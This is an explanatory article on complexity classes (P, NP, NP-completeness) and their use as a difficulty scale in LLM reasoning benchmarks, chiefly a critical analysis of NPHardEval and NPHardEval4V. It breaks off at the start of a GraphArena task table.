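# Complexity classes as a measure of task difficulty in LLM reasoning benchmarks

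## What complexity classes say about a problem

Computational complexity theory studies how the time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. Theorists group problems with similar growth into complexity classes. The best-known are P, whose problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Theorists developed these classes for people who write algorithms. More recently, designers of benchmarks for large language models have used them as a scale of difficulty, with problems in P as an easy tier and problems labeled "NP-complete" or "NP-hard" as a hard one.

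Whether complexity classes are a suitable scale of difficulty for language models depends on what the classes measure. Their definitions are short, and one old puzzle can illustrate nearly all of them.

### Problems, instances and growth

In the standard textbook *Computers and Intractability*, Garey and Johnson (1979) distinguish between a problem, which is a general question, and an instance, which is one concrete case of it. They use the example of a travelling salesman who must visit each of a number of cities exactly once and return home by the shortest tour. The problem covers any number of cities and any distances between them. Their sample instance has four cities, with distances of 10 between cities 1 and 2, 5 between 1 and 3, 9 between 1 and 4, 6 between 2 and 3, 9 between 2 and 4, and 3 between 3 and 4. The shortest tour is 1, 2, 4, 3 and back to 1, with length 10 + 9 + 3 + 5 =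 27. The only two other tours have lengths 28 and 29. Finding the shortest tour solves this instance, but an algorithm solves the problem only if it gives a correct answer on every instance.

Trying every tour is practical for four cities but soon becomes impractical as cities are added. There are (n − 1)!/2 tours of n cities, because the cities after the home city can come in any order, and the count is halved since a tour has the same length in both directions. Five cities have 12 tours, which a person can check by hand. Fifteen have about 43.6 billion, which would take twelve hours on a computer that checks a million tours a second. Twenty cities would take the same computer more than 1,900 years.

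Complexity theorists describe this sort of growth with a function. For each input length, the function gives the longest time that an algorithm takes on any instance of that length, and the length is simply the number of symbols in the written instance (32 for the four-city example, in the notation that Garey and Johnson choose). An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n⁵, bounds that function up to a constant factor. With exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, each extra unit of length multiplies the time. Garey and Johnson worked out what this means for a machine that performs one step per microsecond:

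| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 0.0001 seconds | 0.0004 seconds | 0.0016 seconds | 0.0036 seconds |
| n⁵ | 0.1 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 2ⁿ | 0.001 seconds | 1 second | 12.7 days | 366 centuries |

Faster hardware hardly helps in the last row. A computer a thousand times as fast would almost quadruple the size of the largest input that the n⁵ algorithm can handle in an hour, but add only about 10 to that size for the 2ⁿ algorithm. Garey and Johnson also note that most exponential algorithms are variations on exhaustive search, whereas polynomial ones usually depend on insight into the structure of the problem.

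Whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time does not depend on the choice of realistic computer model or sensible encoding. Realistic models can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, and sensible encodings of an instance differ in length by at most a polynomial.

### P, NP and certificates

The classes P and NP contain decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers. P is the set of decision problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. For example, "Is there a route from Leeds to Dover no longer than 450 km?" is an instance of a problem in P, because well-known algorithms find the shortest route between two points without trying every path.

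The travelling salesman problem has three versions. The decision version is to determine whether a tour of, say, 100 km or less exists. The search version is to find such a tour, and the optimisation version is to find the shortest tour.

NP is the set of decision problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate, a proposed solution that a program can check in polynomial time. The name stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial" as is often assumed, and refers to an imaginary machine that can follow any number of computations at once. Goldreich (2008), in *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, avoids this machine as far as possible because it leaves students wondering why they should care what such a machine can do. Goldreich treats the question of whether P equals NP as the question of whether finding a solution is harder than checking one. Every problem in P is also in NP,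 because a program that can solve the problem in polynomial time can confirm a yes-answer without using the certificate.

In the decision version of the traveling salesman problem, the certificate is a tour. Suppose the question is whether fifteen cities have a tour of 100 km or less, and someone presents a list of the cities in order. A program confirms that each city occurs once, adds up the fifteen distances and gets 97 km. This proves that such a tour exists, however long the list took to find.

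The same list does not prove that 97 km is the shortest possible length. Proving that requires showing that none of the other 43.6 billion tours is shorter, and nobody knows a form of proof for this that is always short. If all distances are whole kilometres, the claim "97 km is the minimum" means that a tour of 97 km exists and that no tour of 96 km or less exists. The list certifies the first part, but the second is a "no" to the decision question "Is there a tour of 96 km or less?", and the definition of NP requires certificates only for "yes" answers.

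### From yes-or-no questions to the shortest tour

The optimisation version is not much harder than the decision version in the polynomial-time sense, and a guessing game shows why.

In the four-city instance, a machine that instantly answers the decision question can also be used to find the length of the shortest tour. No distance exceeds 10, so that length is between 0 and 40. The first question is whether there is a tour of length 20 or less, and the answer is no. The answer is yes for 30, no for 25, yes for 28, yes for 27 and no for 26, so six questions establish that the minimum is 27. This method is called binary search, and each answer roughly halves the remaining range. For fifteen cities with whole-number distances of up to 100 km, the minimum is between 0 and 1,500 km, and 11 questions are enough. Measuring in units of 100 metres makes the range ten times as large but adds only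 three questions. The number of questions therefore grows with the number of digits in the distances, which are part of the input length.

We can also use the machine to find the tour itself. Taking each pair of cities in turn, we raise the distance between them so high that no shortest tour could use that connection, then ask whether a tour of the minimum length still exists. If it does, we keep the higher distance, and otherwise we restore the original. After we have checked all 105 pairs of the fifteen cities, the connections that still have their original distances form one shortest tour. The whole procedure, including finding the minimum length, takes 116 questions.

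Goldreich proves that, for any problem in which a program can compute a solution's value in polynomial time, finding a solution that meets a threshold and finding the best solution are computationally equivalent, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either task would yield one for the other. The equivalence does not cover checking solutions. Goldreich notes that when solutions to the underlying problem are easy to recognise, so are those that meet a threshold, but optimal ones may not be.

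### Reductions and the hardest problems in NP

Binary search is an example of a reduction, a polynomial-time method of solving one problem using another. Cook (1971) defined the idea in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* using an "oracle", a device that answers questions about the second problem in a single step. If a program with access to the oracle can solve the first problem in polynomial time, the first reduces to the second. Replacing the oracle with a fast algorithm for the second problem would give a fast algorithm for the first, so the second problem is at least as hard as the first.

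The Hamiltonian circuit problem can be reduced to the travelling salesman problem. The Hamiltonian circuit problem is to decide whether a map, on which only some pairs of towns are joined by direct roads, has a round trip along those roads that visits every town exactly once. The reduction assigns a distance of 1 to each pair of towns with a direct road and 2 to every other pair. With n towns, a tour of length n exists exactly when the round trip exists, because a single missing road would push the total above n. A fast method for the travelling salesman decision problem would therefore also give a fast method for the Hamiltonian circuit problem.

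Cook's main theorem implies that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of true and false for the variables. (Cook stated the theorem for tautologies, formulas that are always true. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable.) The reduction builds a formula that describes the computation that checks a certificate. This formula has polynomial length because the computation takes a polynomial number of steps. One group of variables records which symbol is in each memory cell at each step, another records the state of the machine, and a third records the cell on which the machine is working. The formula is true only if every step follows from the step before and the machine accepts at some point. It is satisfiable exactly when there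 is a certificate that the machine accepts, so an algorithm for satisfiability could be used to solve every problem in NP.

Leonid Levin arrived at the concept of NP-completeness independently, as Johnson (2012) recounts in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*. Richard Karp's *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* (1972) showed how widely the concept applied. It used reductions to link many classic routing, covering, matching and sequencing problems, and concluded that either each of them has a polynomial-time algorithm or none does. The decision version of the travelling salesman problem belongs to this family.

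A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and is in NP. The course notes *ICS 311 #24* define NP-completeness the same way.

NP-complete problems are therefore the problems that are both in NP and NP-hard. Because every NP-complete problem is also NP-hard, P, NP-complete and NP-hard are not three successive levels of difficulty. Some NP-hard problems lie far beyond NP. One is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Garey and Johnson recall Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide this for every program and input. The problem is NP-hard because one can test a formula for satisfiability by writing a program that tries all the assignments and stops only if one of them works, then asking whether it stops. There are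 also classes above NP whose problems algorithms can solve. Other NP-hard problems fall outside NP only because of the form of their answer. The optimisation version of the salesman's problem asks for a tour, not a yes or a no, so by definition it is not in NP and cannot be NP-complete. Yet 116 questions to the NP-complete decision version were enough to solve it for fifteen cities. A benchmark that puts the decision version in one tier and the optimisation version in the next changes the form of the question and what a scorer must verify, but the second tier does not need fundamentally more time.

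### Worst cases, growth and single instances

Complexity classes describe the worst case. Garey and Johnson warn that an algorithm with a worst-case time complexity of 2ⁿ needs that many steps on at least one instance of size n, but most instances may need far fewer. They cite the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which takes exponential time on specially built inputs but has an impressive record of running quickly in practice. The traveling salesman problem also has easy instances. If fifteen cities are evenly spaced around a circular lake and distances are straight lines, the shortest tour visits them in order around the shore.

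How common the easy instances are is a separate question that is hard to answer. Karp (2010), in a new introduction to *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, recalls trying in the mid-1970s to explain why simple rules of thumb so often come close to the optimum on NP-hard problems. He successfully analysed instances drawn at random from simple probability distributions, but nobody could show that these resembled the instances that arise in practice, and the success of the rules of thumb "remains a mystery". Similarly, when a benchmark generates its instances at random, the problem's complexity class does not show whether the generator tends to produce hard ones. For some problems, changing a single setting of the generator sharply changes how difficult the instances are.

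A class also describes how the work grows as inputs get longer without limit, so it doesn't determine how hard a problem is at any particular size. In the table above, the 2ⁿ algorithm is faster than the n⁵ algorithm at n = 20. The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is meaningful only because an algorithm has to handle inputs of every length. For any fixed maximum size, a programmer could in principle store the answer to every instance in an enormous table and look it up. This matters for language models because each instance has to fit into a prompt, which limits its size. A traveling salesman task with five cities has only 12 possible tours and is easier to solve by hand than sorting a thousand numbers, even though the traveling salesman problem is NP-complete and sorting takes polynomial time.

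Strictly speaking, a single instance has no complexity class. A program that only prints "27" solves the four-city example immediately. Even a large collection of instances may not belong to the same class as the problem they come from, because restricting the instances creates a new problem. Cook's paper contains an early example. Put in terms of satisfiability, the logic problem remains as hard when each clause of the formula has at most three terms, but is in P when each clause has at most two.

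The boundary between P and the NP-complete problems separates easy from hard only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. If the two classes are equal, every NP-complete problem has a polynomial algorithm that no one has found yet. Karp opened his 1972 paper by announcing theorems that "strongly suggest, but do not imply" that the problems are hard (quoted in Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems*, 2005). Garey and Johnson joke about the lack of proof by imagining an employee who tells the boss, "I can't find an efficient algorithm, but neither can all these famous people," after failing to prove a task impossible.

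No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, ranks P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The same blog's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. That algorithm beats exponential time on a standard NP-complete problem but still needs more than polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, and the case for treating NP-complete problems as hard is about as strong as it can be without a proof. If they are right, NP also contains problems that are neither in P nor NP-complete, as Goldreich notes, so a benchmark's P and NP-complete tiers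 would leave out part of NP.

### Why benchmark designers turned to classes

Cook saw a use for complexity theory in evaluation long before language models existed. At the end of the 1971 paper, Cook complained that dozens of automatic theorem provers, programs that search for mathematical proofs, had appeared without any good basis for comparing them. Cook called performance on examples "a good criterion, but not sufficient", and thought a theoretical measure might bring out fundamental limitations. Cook wanted to measure the procedures themselves, whereas benchmark designers apply the theory to the tasks, but their dissatisfaction with test examples is much the same.

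The designer of a reasoning benchmark needs a basis for calling one task harder than another. Designers often use the school year in which pupils meet a question, the share of people who get it right, or the judgement of experts, all of which measure difficulty for humans. A problem's complexity class is established by theorems and stays the same whoever attempts the problem. Many problems have already been classified. The appendix to Garey and Johnson's book has more than 300 main entries, and Karp says in the popular article *P Versus NP* that thousands of problems have been proved equivalent.

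Benchmark designers can generate as many instances of each of those problems as they want. For example, a short program can pick a number of cities, assign random distances between them, and make the task harder by adding cities. Fixed sets of questions tend to leak onto the web and then into language models' training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Newly generated instances avoid most of that risk, although a model may still have learned the general method from textbooks.

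Scoring needs no human judge either, but the amount of work depends on the version of the problem. For a search task, a program checks the certificate by adding up the tour's length and comparing the total with the threshold. The designer must make sure that a solution exists, for example by choosing a tour first and building the instance around it (a planted instance). Decision tasks are simple to mark once the designer knows the right answer, but a model that guesses will be right about half the time if yes and no are equally common. For an optimisation task, the scorer needs the true optimum, so the designer must first solve every instance with an exact algorithm. This is feasible for a dozen or so cities but takes a lot of computation at the sizes where the problem's hardness becomes noticeable.

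## NPHardEval and its three classes

NPHardEval, which five researchers at the University of Michigan and Rutgers University built in 2023, made grading by complexity class well known. In *NPHardEval*, Fan, Hua and colleagues (2024) complained that earlier reasoning benchmarks had no rigorous measure of how much reasoning a question demands. They also worried that models could overfit to fixed, public questions, and that some benchmarks needed people to mark the answers. To address these problems, they took well-known problems from complexity theory, sorted them by class, and used programs to write and mark the questions. The preprint, *NPHardEval* (2023), described the result as the first reasoning benchmark based on complexity classes, although an earlier study had compared classes on the satisfiability of English sentences.

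### Nine tasks in three tiers

NPHardEval has a P tier, an NP-complete tier and an NP-hard tier, with three tasks in each.

| Tier | Task | Answer | Level 1 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Sorted array search | Position of a number in a sorted list | 3 numbers | 12 numbers |
| P | Edit distance | Fewest changes that turn one string into another | 3 letters each | 12 letters each |
| P | Shortest path | A path and its length | 4 nodes, 5 edges | 13 nodes, 14 edges |
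| NP-complete | Travelling salesman, decision version | Yes or no | 4 cities | 13 cities |
| NP-complete | Graph colouring, decision version | Yes or no | 6 nodes, 6 edges | 15 nodes, 24 edges |
| NP-complete | Knapsack | A set of items | 4 items, capacity 20 | 13 items, capacity 65 |
| NP-hard | Travelling salesman, optimisation version | The shortest tour | 4 cities | 13 cities |
| NP-hard | Graph colouring, optimisation version | A colour for every node | 6 nodes, 6 edges | 15 nodes, 24 edges |
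| NP-hard | Meeting scheduling | A timetable | 2 meetings, 3 people, 4 time slots | 11 meetings, 12 people, 13 time slots |

In the edit distance task, a change means inserting, deleting or substituting one letter. In graph colouring, the solver colours the nodes of a network so that no two nodes joined by an edge share a colour. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the solver chooses items to maximise their total value without exceeding a weight limit.

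Each task has ten difficulty levels with ten questions at each, so there are 100 questions per task and 900 in all. Instance size rises by a fixed step from one level to the next. In graph colouring, for example, each level adds one node and an average of two edges.

Equal increases in problem size add unequal amounts of work. Four cities have 3 possible tours, while thirteen have 239,500,800, which would take a computer about four minutes to check at a million tours a second. In the shortest path task, the networks always have one more edge than they have nodes, and a connected network like this has at most four routes between any two nodes, regardless of its size. A level-10 question therefore has a longer list of edges to read than a level-1 question, but still no more than four routes to compare.

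Fan and colleagues left out several standard problems because they wanted to test logic rather than arithmetic, at which the models of 2023 were unreliable. They excluded prime testing and linear equations from P, 3-SAT from the NP-complete problems and integer linear programming from the NP-hard ones, calling them all "math-intensive". This is a strange description of 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with three terms in each clause, because its formulas contain no numbers. The knapsack, shortest path and travelling salesman tasks, which they kept, all require addition.

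They also have no tier for problems that are in NP but neither in P nor NP-complete. As examples of such problems they named integer factorisation and the discrete logarithm, and they ruled them out as heavy on calculation. (Nobody has proved that either problem lies outside P.)

NPHardEval also omits maximum flow, the problem of sending as much as possible through a network whose links have limited capacity. The problem is in P and has fast algorithms, but Fan and colleagues dropped it because most open-source models could not produce an answer in roughly the right format. Those models thus could not even attempt a problem from the "easy" class, and omitting it probably made the P tier look easier.

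The team planned to replace all 900 questions every month to stop models from memorising them. They expected each task to accumulate 1,200 questions, for a total of 10,800.

### Weighted accuracy

A model receives each question without worked examples and must put its answer in a prescribed format, which a program then reads and checks. The main score is weighted accuracy. If A₁ is the share of questions that the model gets right at level 1, A₂ the share at level 2 and so on, and w₁, w₂, … are the weights of the levels, then

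weighted accuracy = (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₁₀A₁₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀).

Each level's weight is its number, so the weights add up to 55. A model that answers every question correctly at levels 1 to 5 and none at levels 6 to 10 gets half the questions right, but its weighted accuracy is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/55 = 15/55, or 27%. A model that answered only the level 10 questions correctly would score 10/55, or 18%. Complexity theory does not justify this choice of weights, and Fan and colleagues concede that they are a "simplistic weighting heuristic".

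NPHardEval also reports a failure rate, the share of questions for which the testing program could not read any of a model's answers in up to ten tries. On sorted array search, the open-source models MPT-30B and Phi-1.5 had a failure rate of 100% and a weighted accuracy of zero. Weighted accuracy therefore depends on both a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to follow instructions about format.

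### What the models of 2023 scored

Fan and colleagues tested five proprietary models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2) and seven open-source models (Mistral-7B, Vicuna-13B, Qwen-14B, MPT-30B, Yi-34B, Phi-1.5 and Phi-2). All of them are long out of date, so their scores are now useful for testing whether complexity class tracks task difficulty, not for measuring what language models can do.

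The average weighted accuracy was 0.24 on the P tier, 0.25 on the NP-complete tier and 0.02 on the NP-hard tier. Fan and colleagues compared the tiers in pairs using the Wilcoxon test, which checks whether the differences between matched scores tend to go one way. Scores were significantly lower on the NP-hard tier than on each of the others, but did not differ significantly between P and NP-complete. They nevertheless describe a general trend of all models losing accuracy as complexity increases. Hugging Face's *NPHardEval Leaderboard*, the announcement of a public ranking, is more cautious, noting that accuracy does not always fall steadily from class to class and that Claude 2 did best on the NP-complete questions.

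Scores for single tasks show how little the tiers have in common inside. The preprint has figures for four of the models on every task except meeting scheduling:

| Tier | Task | GPT-4 Turbo | Qwen-14B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Sorted array search | 1.000 | 0.705 | 0.149 | 0.191 |
| P | Edit distance | 0.536 | 0.269 | 0.058 | 0.009 |
| P | Shortest path | 0.629 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
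| NP-complete | Travelling salesman, decision | 0.140 | 0.416 | 0.627 | 0.015 |
| NP-complete | Graph colouring, decision | 0.733 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.120 |
| NP-complete | Knapsack | 0.187 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NP-hard | Travelling salesman, optimisation | 0.082 | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| NP-hard | Graph colouring, optimisation | 0.076 | 0.024 | 0.209 | 0.013 |

GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered every question on sorted array search (finding a number in a sorted list), but only about half, by weight, on edit distance (counting the changes between two strings). Across all twelve models, the average was 0.42 on sorted array search and 0.15 on edit distance. Both tasks are in P, yet the gap of 0.27 between them is larger than the gap of 0.22 between the P and NP-hard tiers. Only GPT-4 Turbo answered any meeting scheduling questions correctly, and it got few of them right.

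The difficulty levels also affected scores differently from task to task. The team made a second, harder set of questions at levels 11 to 20. GPT-4 Turbo's score on edit distance fell from 0.536 on the first set to 0.051 on the second. Its score on shortest path rose slightly, from 0.629 to 0.682, which might be expected if larger networks of this kind do not offer more routes.

### Guessing and the missing first step

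Accuracy did not drop between P and NP-complete tasks, although it should have if complexity classes were a good scale of difficulty for these models. The most likely reason is that two of the three NP-complete tasks are yes-or-no questions, which a model can answer correctly without solving the underlying problem.

If yes and no are equally common at every level, random guessing gives a weighted accuracy of 0.5, whatever the weights are. A program that guessed on both decision tasks and left every knapsack question blank would average 0.33 on the NP-complete tier. The twelve models averaged 0.25. They could score lower than the guessing program because some of them gave no usable answers. MPT-30B and Phi-1.5 got nothing right on any NP-complete task. Guessing scores far lower on tasks where the answer is a path, a tour or a colouring.

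The travelling salesman scores in the table are hard to explain any other way. On the decision questions at levels 1 to 10, Mistral-7B, a small open-source model, scored 0.627 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.140. On the optimisation version, Mistral-7B found no shortest tours, while GPT-4 Turbo found a few. Mistral-7B is therefore unlikely to have been comparing tours when it answered the decision questions. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.140 is so far below 0.5 that it is also a poor measure of skill. Either many of its answers were unreadable or it strongly favoured the wrong answer.

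The distance limit may have made such leanings matter more. NPHardEval sets it at 0.75 of the "total possible distance", and a fixed fraction does not keep yes and no answers in balance. If the total is that of a long or typical tour, for instance, the limit becomes easier to meet as cities are added, because the shortest of millions of tours is far shorter than a typical one. Nearly all of the heavily weighted questions would then have the answer yes, so a model would do well by defaulting to yes and badly by defaulting to no.

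Graph colouring allows a closer comparison because the decision and optimisation versions use graphs of the same sizes. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.733 when it had to say whether a colouring exists and 0.076 when it had to produce one. A solver that answered the decision question by finding a colouring could also write it down.

Knapsack is the only NP-complete task in NPHardEval without a yes-or-no answer, and only GPT-4 Turbo made meaningful progress on it. Scores are high on the other NP-complete tasks, where guessing works, but scores on Knapsack are close to those on the NP-hard tasks.

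Fan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem among their study's limitations. They write that true-or-false scoring of the decision tasks makes lucky answers hard to rule out, which could inflate the results, and they suggest repeated trials or statistical corrections. They do not apply this point to their own averages, though doing so would remove most of the evidence that the models handled NP-complete problems as well as problems in P.

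The drop to 0.02 on the NP-hard tier is much harder to attribute to chance, but it does not show that complexity class was the cause. To score on the travelling salesman task, a model must find the shortest of up to 240 million tours, and a tour that is 1% too long scores zero. Shortest path questions also require the best answer, but from at most four candidates. The number of candidates, the length of the answer and the strictness of the marking all change with the class, so their effects cannot be separated using this benchmark.

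Some of the scores were also unstable. Fan and colleagues ran eight models on three versions of the benchmark and computed the variance of each model's score on each task. The average variance was 0.0072 (a standard deviation of about 0.08), and roughly half of the variances were close to zero. The largest was 0.1114 (a standard deviation of about 0.33), so at least one model's score on one task shifted by a large part of the scale when only the questions changed. The team chose 100 questions per task to keep the margin of error at 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the drop to 0.02 but too large to rank models with close scores.

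### Training on the questions

NPHardEval's monthly updates are only useful if training on old questions does not inflate scores on new ones. NPHardEval tests this by fine-tuning three open-source models, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, on questions and correct answers from one to five past versions of the benchmark, and testing each model after every round. It leaves out meeting scheduling because those questions have no single correct answer.

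Scores on the P tasks rose. On sorted array search, Mistral-7B went from 0.149 to 1.000 after five rounds and Phi-2 from 0.191 to 0.982. On shortest path, Qwen-14B went from 0.018 to 0.404, which the team considered comparable to GPT-4 Turbo's 0.629. This improvement did not carry over to levels 11 to 20, where Qwen-14B ended slightly below its starting score.

Both models' scores on the NP-complete decision versions of the travelling salesman and graph colouring problems fell to zero after one round of training and stayed there through all five rounds. Mistral-7B had started at 0.627 on travelling salesman and 0.580 on graph colouring. On the NP-hard version of graph colouring, Mistral-7B's score fell from 0.209 to zero, while Qwen-14B's rose to 0.249 after two rounds before falling back.

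Fan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the inherent difficulty of NP-complete problems, which they think models can hardly learn from bare questions and answers. That would explain a failure to improve, but not a score of exactly zero on 100 yes-or-no questions. A model that has learned nothing about the travelling salesman problem should still get some answers right by chance. To get every one wrong, it must either have stopped giving answers that the program could read or have given the same wrong answer throughout. Either would be a side effect of training and have little to do with the complexity of the problem.

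The gains on the P tasks also call for some caution, at least for edit distance. At each level, the two strings are the same length, and the alphabet has twice as many letters as each string. If the letters are random, the strings have so little in common that replacing every letter often takes the fewest edits. By a rough calculation, a model that always answered with the length of the string would be right about half the time. After five rounds, Mistral-7B scored 0.391 and Phi-2 0.378. They could have reached those scores by learning an approximate version of this rule, without learning to compute an edit distance.

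A further experiment put five solved examples in the prompt, taken from levels up to five steps easier or harder than the question. It covered only sorted array search and edit distance, so its results can't be used to compare the classes. The proprietary models performed about equally well with easy and hard examples, and NPHardEval concluded that they were learning the method. Several open-source models did worse with easy examples, which it took as a sign of mimicry. One of them, Yi-34B, scored 0.620 on sorted array search with no examples and between 0.048 and 0.143 with easier ones. About nine in ten of its answers with easier examples were unreadable, which suggests a simpler explanation than mimicry.

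### Do the tasks belong in their tiers?

NPHardEval aims to draw each task only from the part of its class that does not overlap with the others. For the NP-hard tier, it describes the chosen problems as "not reducible to NP-complete problems". The travelling salesman problem does not meet this condition, because its optimisation version reduces to the NP-complete decision version by binary search. The same method works for finding the smallest number of colours that a graph needs.

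NPHardEval puts knapsack in its NP-complete tier. The NP-complete version of knapsack is a decision problem about whether some set of items fits and is worth at least a given amount. Fan and colleagues define their task as maximising the total value, which makes it an optimisation problem. By the reasoning that put the shortest tour in the NP-hard tier, knapsack should be there too. Moving it would leave only yes-or-no questions in the NP-complete tier.

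The published settings also make many of the knapsack instances trivial. At level 5 there are eight items, none heavier than 5, and the knapsack holds 40, so the best choice is to take everything. The same is true at levels 1 to 4. From level 6 onwards the total weight can exceed the capacity, but at level 6 it averages 31.5 and the knapsack holds 45. If the questions followed these settings, a program that always packed every item would have scored at least 15/55, or 0.27, on this NP-complete problem, compared with 0.187 for GPT-4 Turbo.

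Meeting scheduling has a different defect. In the formal definition, the solver picks a set of time slots so that as many people as possible are free during at least one of them. The formula doesn't limit how many slots the solver may pick, so the problem is easy: picking all of them is always optimal. The verbal description adds that meetings must not overlap and that rooms have limited capacity. Constraints like these can make scheduling hard, but the formula omits them.

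### A graph with six vertices

Fan and colleagues print one complete example from the NP-hard tier, with the question and GPT-4 Turbo's answer. It is a graph colouring instance with six vertices (nodes), numbered 1 to 6, and four edges: 1–6, 2–6, 3–4 and 3–5. The model may use four colours, A, B, C and D.

The instance is small enough to count every possible colouring. Each of the six vertices can have any of four colours, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to colour the graph. The graph has two separate pieces, one with vertex 6 joined to 1 and 2, and the other with vertex 3 joined to 4 and 5. The middle vertex of each piece can have any of the four colours, and each of its neighbours can have any of the other three, so each piece has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 valid colourings and the whole graph has 36 × 36 = 1,296.

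So 1,296 of the 4,096 colourings, or 32%, are correct, and a program that coloured the vertices at random would need about three attempts on average. A solver can avoid guessing by colouring the vertices one at a time, giving each a colour that none of its neighbours has yet. This always works because each vertex has at most two neighbours, which leaves at least two of the four colours available. The method takes polynomial time on any graph of this kind.

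GPT-4 Turbo gave colour A to vertices 1, 2 and 6, B to vertices 3 and 4, and C to vertex 5. Three of the four edges (1–6, 2–6 and 3–4) therefore join vertices of the same colour, and only 3–5 joins vertices of different colours. NPHardEval prints this answer as a sample of the model's output without noting that it is wrong.

In its short explanation, the model treated vertex 3 as a neighbour of vertex 1, vertex 4 as a neighbour of vertex 2, and vertex 6 as a neighbour of vertices 3 and 4. None of these edges exists. The model misread a list of four edges, which is unrelated to the exponential number of colourings that makes large instances hard.

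A model made a similar mistake on a problem from the P tier. It had to find the edit distance between "ieebi" and "ihahc", which is 4 because the first letters match and the other four need replacing. The model answered 5. Fan and colleagues trace the mistake to the last letter of "ihbi", which the model dropped when changing the string into "iha" and then needed an extra step to make up for. In both examples the model lost track of a few symbols, although one problem is in P and the other is labelled NP-hard.

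The label on the colouring example is also questionable. NPHardEval calls the task the optimisation version of graph colouring, but its formal definition asks only for a valid colouring. The example prompt likewise accepts any valid colouring with up to four colours, although the graph needs only two. This is the search version of the problem, since a program can confirm an answer by checking each edge, without knowing the minimum number of colours. The task therefore differs from the NP-complete one mainly in that the model must show its solution.

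Some of these objections overlap with limitations that Fan and colleagues state. They write that a larger variety of questions for each task would have deepened the evaluation, that linear weights may not reflect how difficulty grows, and that results for particular models would soon be out of date. They also propose dividing P more finely by the growth rate of the best algorithms. For example, searching a sorted list takes steps proportional to the logarithm of its length, while finding a shortest path takes more than one step per edge. A finer scale would at least separate two tasks on which the models performed very differently. Fan and colleagues do not include the assignment of tasks to classes among their stated limitations.

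### The same questions as pictures

In March 2024 a larger team with the same two lead researchers adapted the benchmark for models that accept images (Fan, Hua and colleagues, 2024). The new version, *NPHardEval4V*, keeps the nine tasks and three tiers but shows the graphs as diagrams, the knapsack items as blocks and the meeting times as calendars. The team tested nine models, including GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

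NPHardEval4V aims to measure reasoning separately from image recognition and the ability to follow the required answer format. Before scoring a question, it shows the model the picture with the original text and asks five times whether they match. It counts the picture as recognised if the model answers yes at least three times. It then discards questions whose pictures the model did not recognise and answers that the scoring program could not read. The recognition test is a weak filter because a model that always answers yes passes it.

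This time accuracy fell with each harder class. It averaged about 0.2 on P tasks and 0.1 on NP-complete tasks, and no model solved any instance of two NP-hard tasks, the traveling salesman problem and meeting scheduling. On the text questions, after a similar correction for unreadable answers, language models were about as accurate on NP-complete tasks as on P tasks.

However, the new drop between P and NP-complete is weak evidence for the grading. Eight of the nine models got every travelling salesman decision question wrong, although these are yes-or-no questions. The exception was Otter, a small open-source model, and the team suggested that its training data might have contained similar problems. But if each model tended to give one particular answer, that would explain Otter's success equally well, and also the other eight models' zeros. Such a bias may have lowered the NP-complete average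 here, whereas guessing seems to have raised it in the original benchmark.

The team's knapsack example is also easy. It has eight items, with weights of 4, 3, 6, 3, 8, 5, 3 and 5, and a capacity of 40. The weights add up to 37, so everything fits. Two of the weights are higher than the original settings allow for eight items, which suggests the question generator did not follow those settings exactly.

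### The leaderboard since 2024

Both benchmarks offer little information about current models. The scores behind the public ranking are in Hugging Face's *NPHardEval-results*, where in early 2025 the folders still covered only developers whose models were tested in 2023. The last change in Hugging Face's log dates from January 2024, a few weeks after the preprint. Scores for models released in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find anywhere. Researchers who tested later reasoning models on similar problems tended to build new benchmarks. For example, *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the three tiers and uses only NP-complete problems.

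## GraphArena and BeyondBench, which grade by class and size

NPHardEval combined its ten difficulty levels into one weighted score, which makes it hard to tell how much accuracy a model lost to larger instances and how much to a harder complexity class. Two later benchmarks make these effects easier to separate. GraphArena has a polynomial tier and an NP-complete tier, and reports results on small and large instances separately. BeyondBench has an easy suite of polynomial tasks and a hard suite of tasks it labels NP-complete, and varies instance size within individual tasks.

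### Ten tasks on real graphs

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew the instances in *GraphArena* from real networks because they doubted that randomly generated graphs capture the variety of real ones. Their program starts at a random node of a large network and follows edges at random, occasionally returning to the start. The nodes it visits most often become the instance. For the two molecule tasks, the program picks whole molecules of the right size.

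| Tier | Task | What the model must find | Network | Nodes, small | Nodes, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
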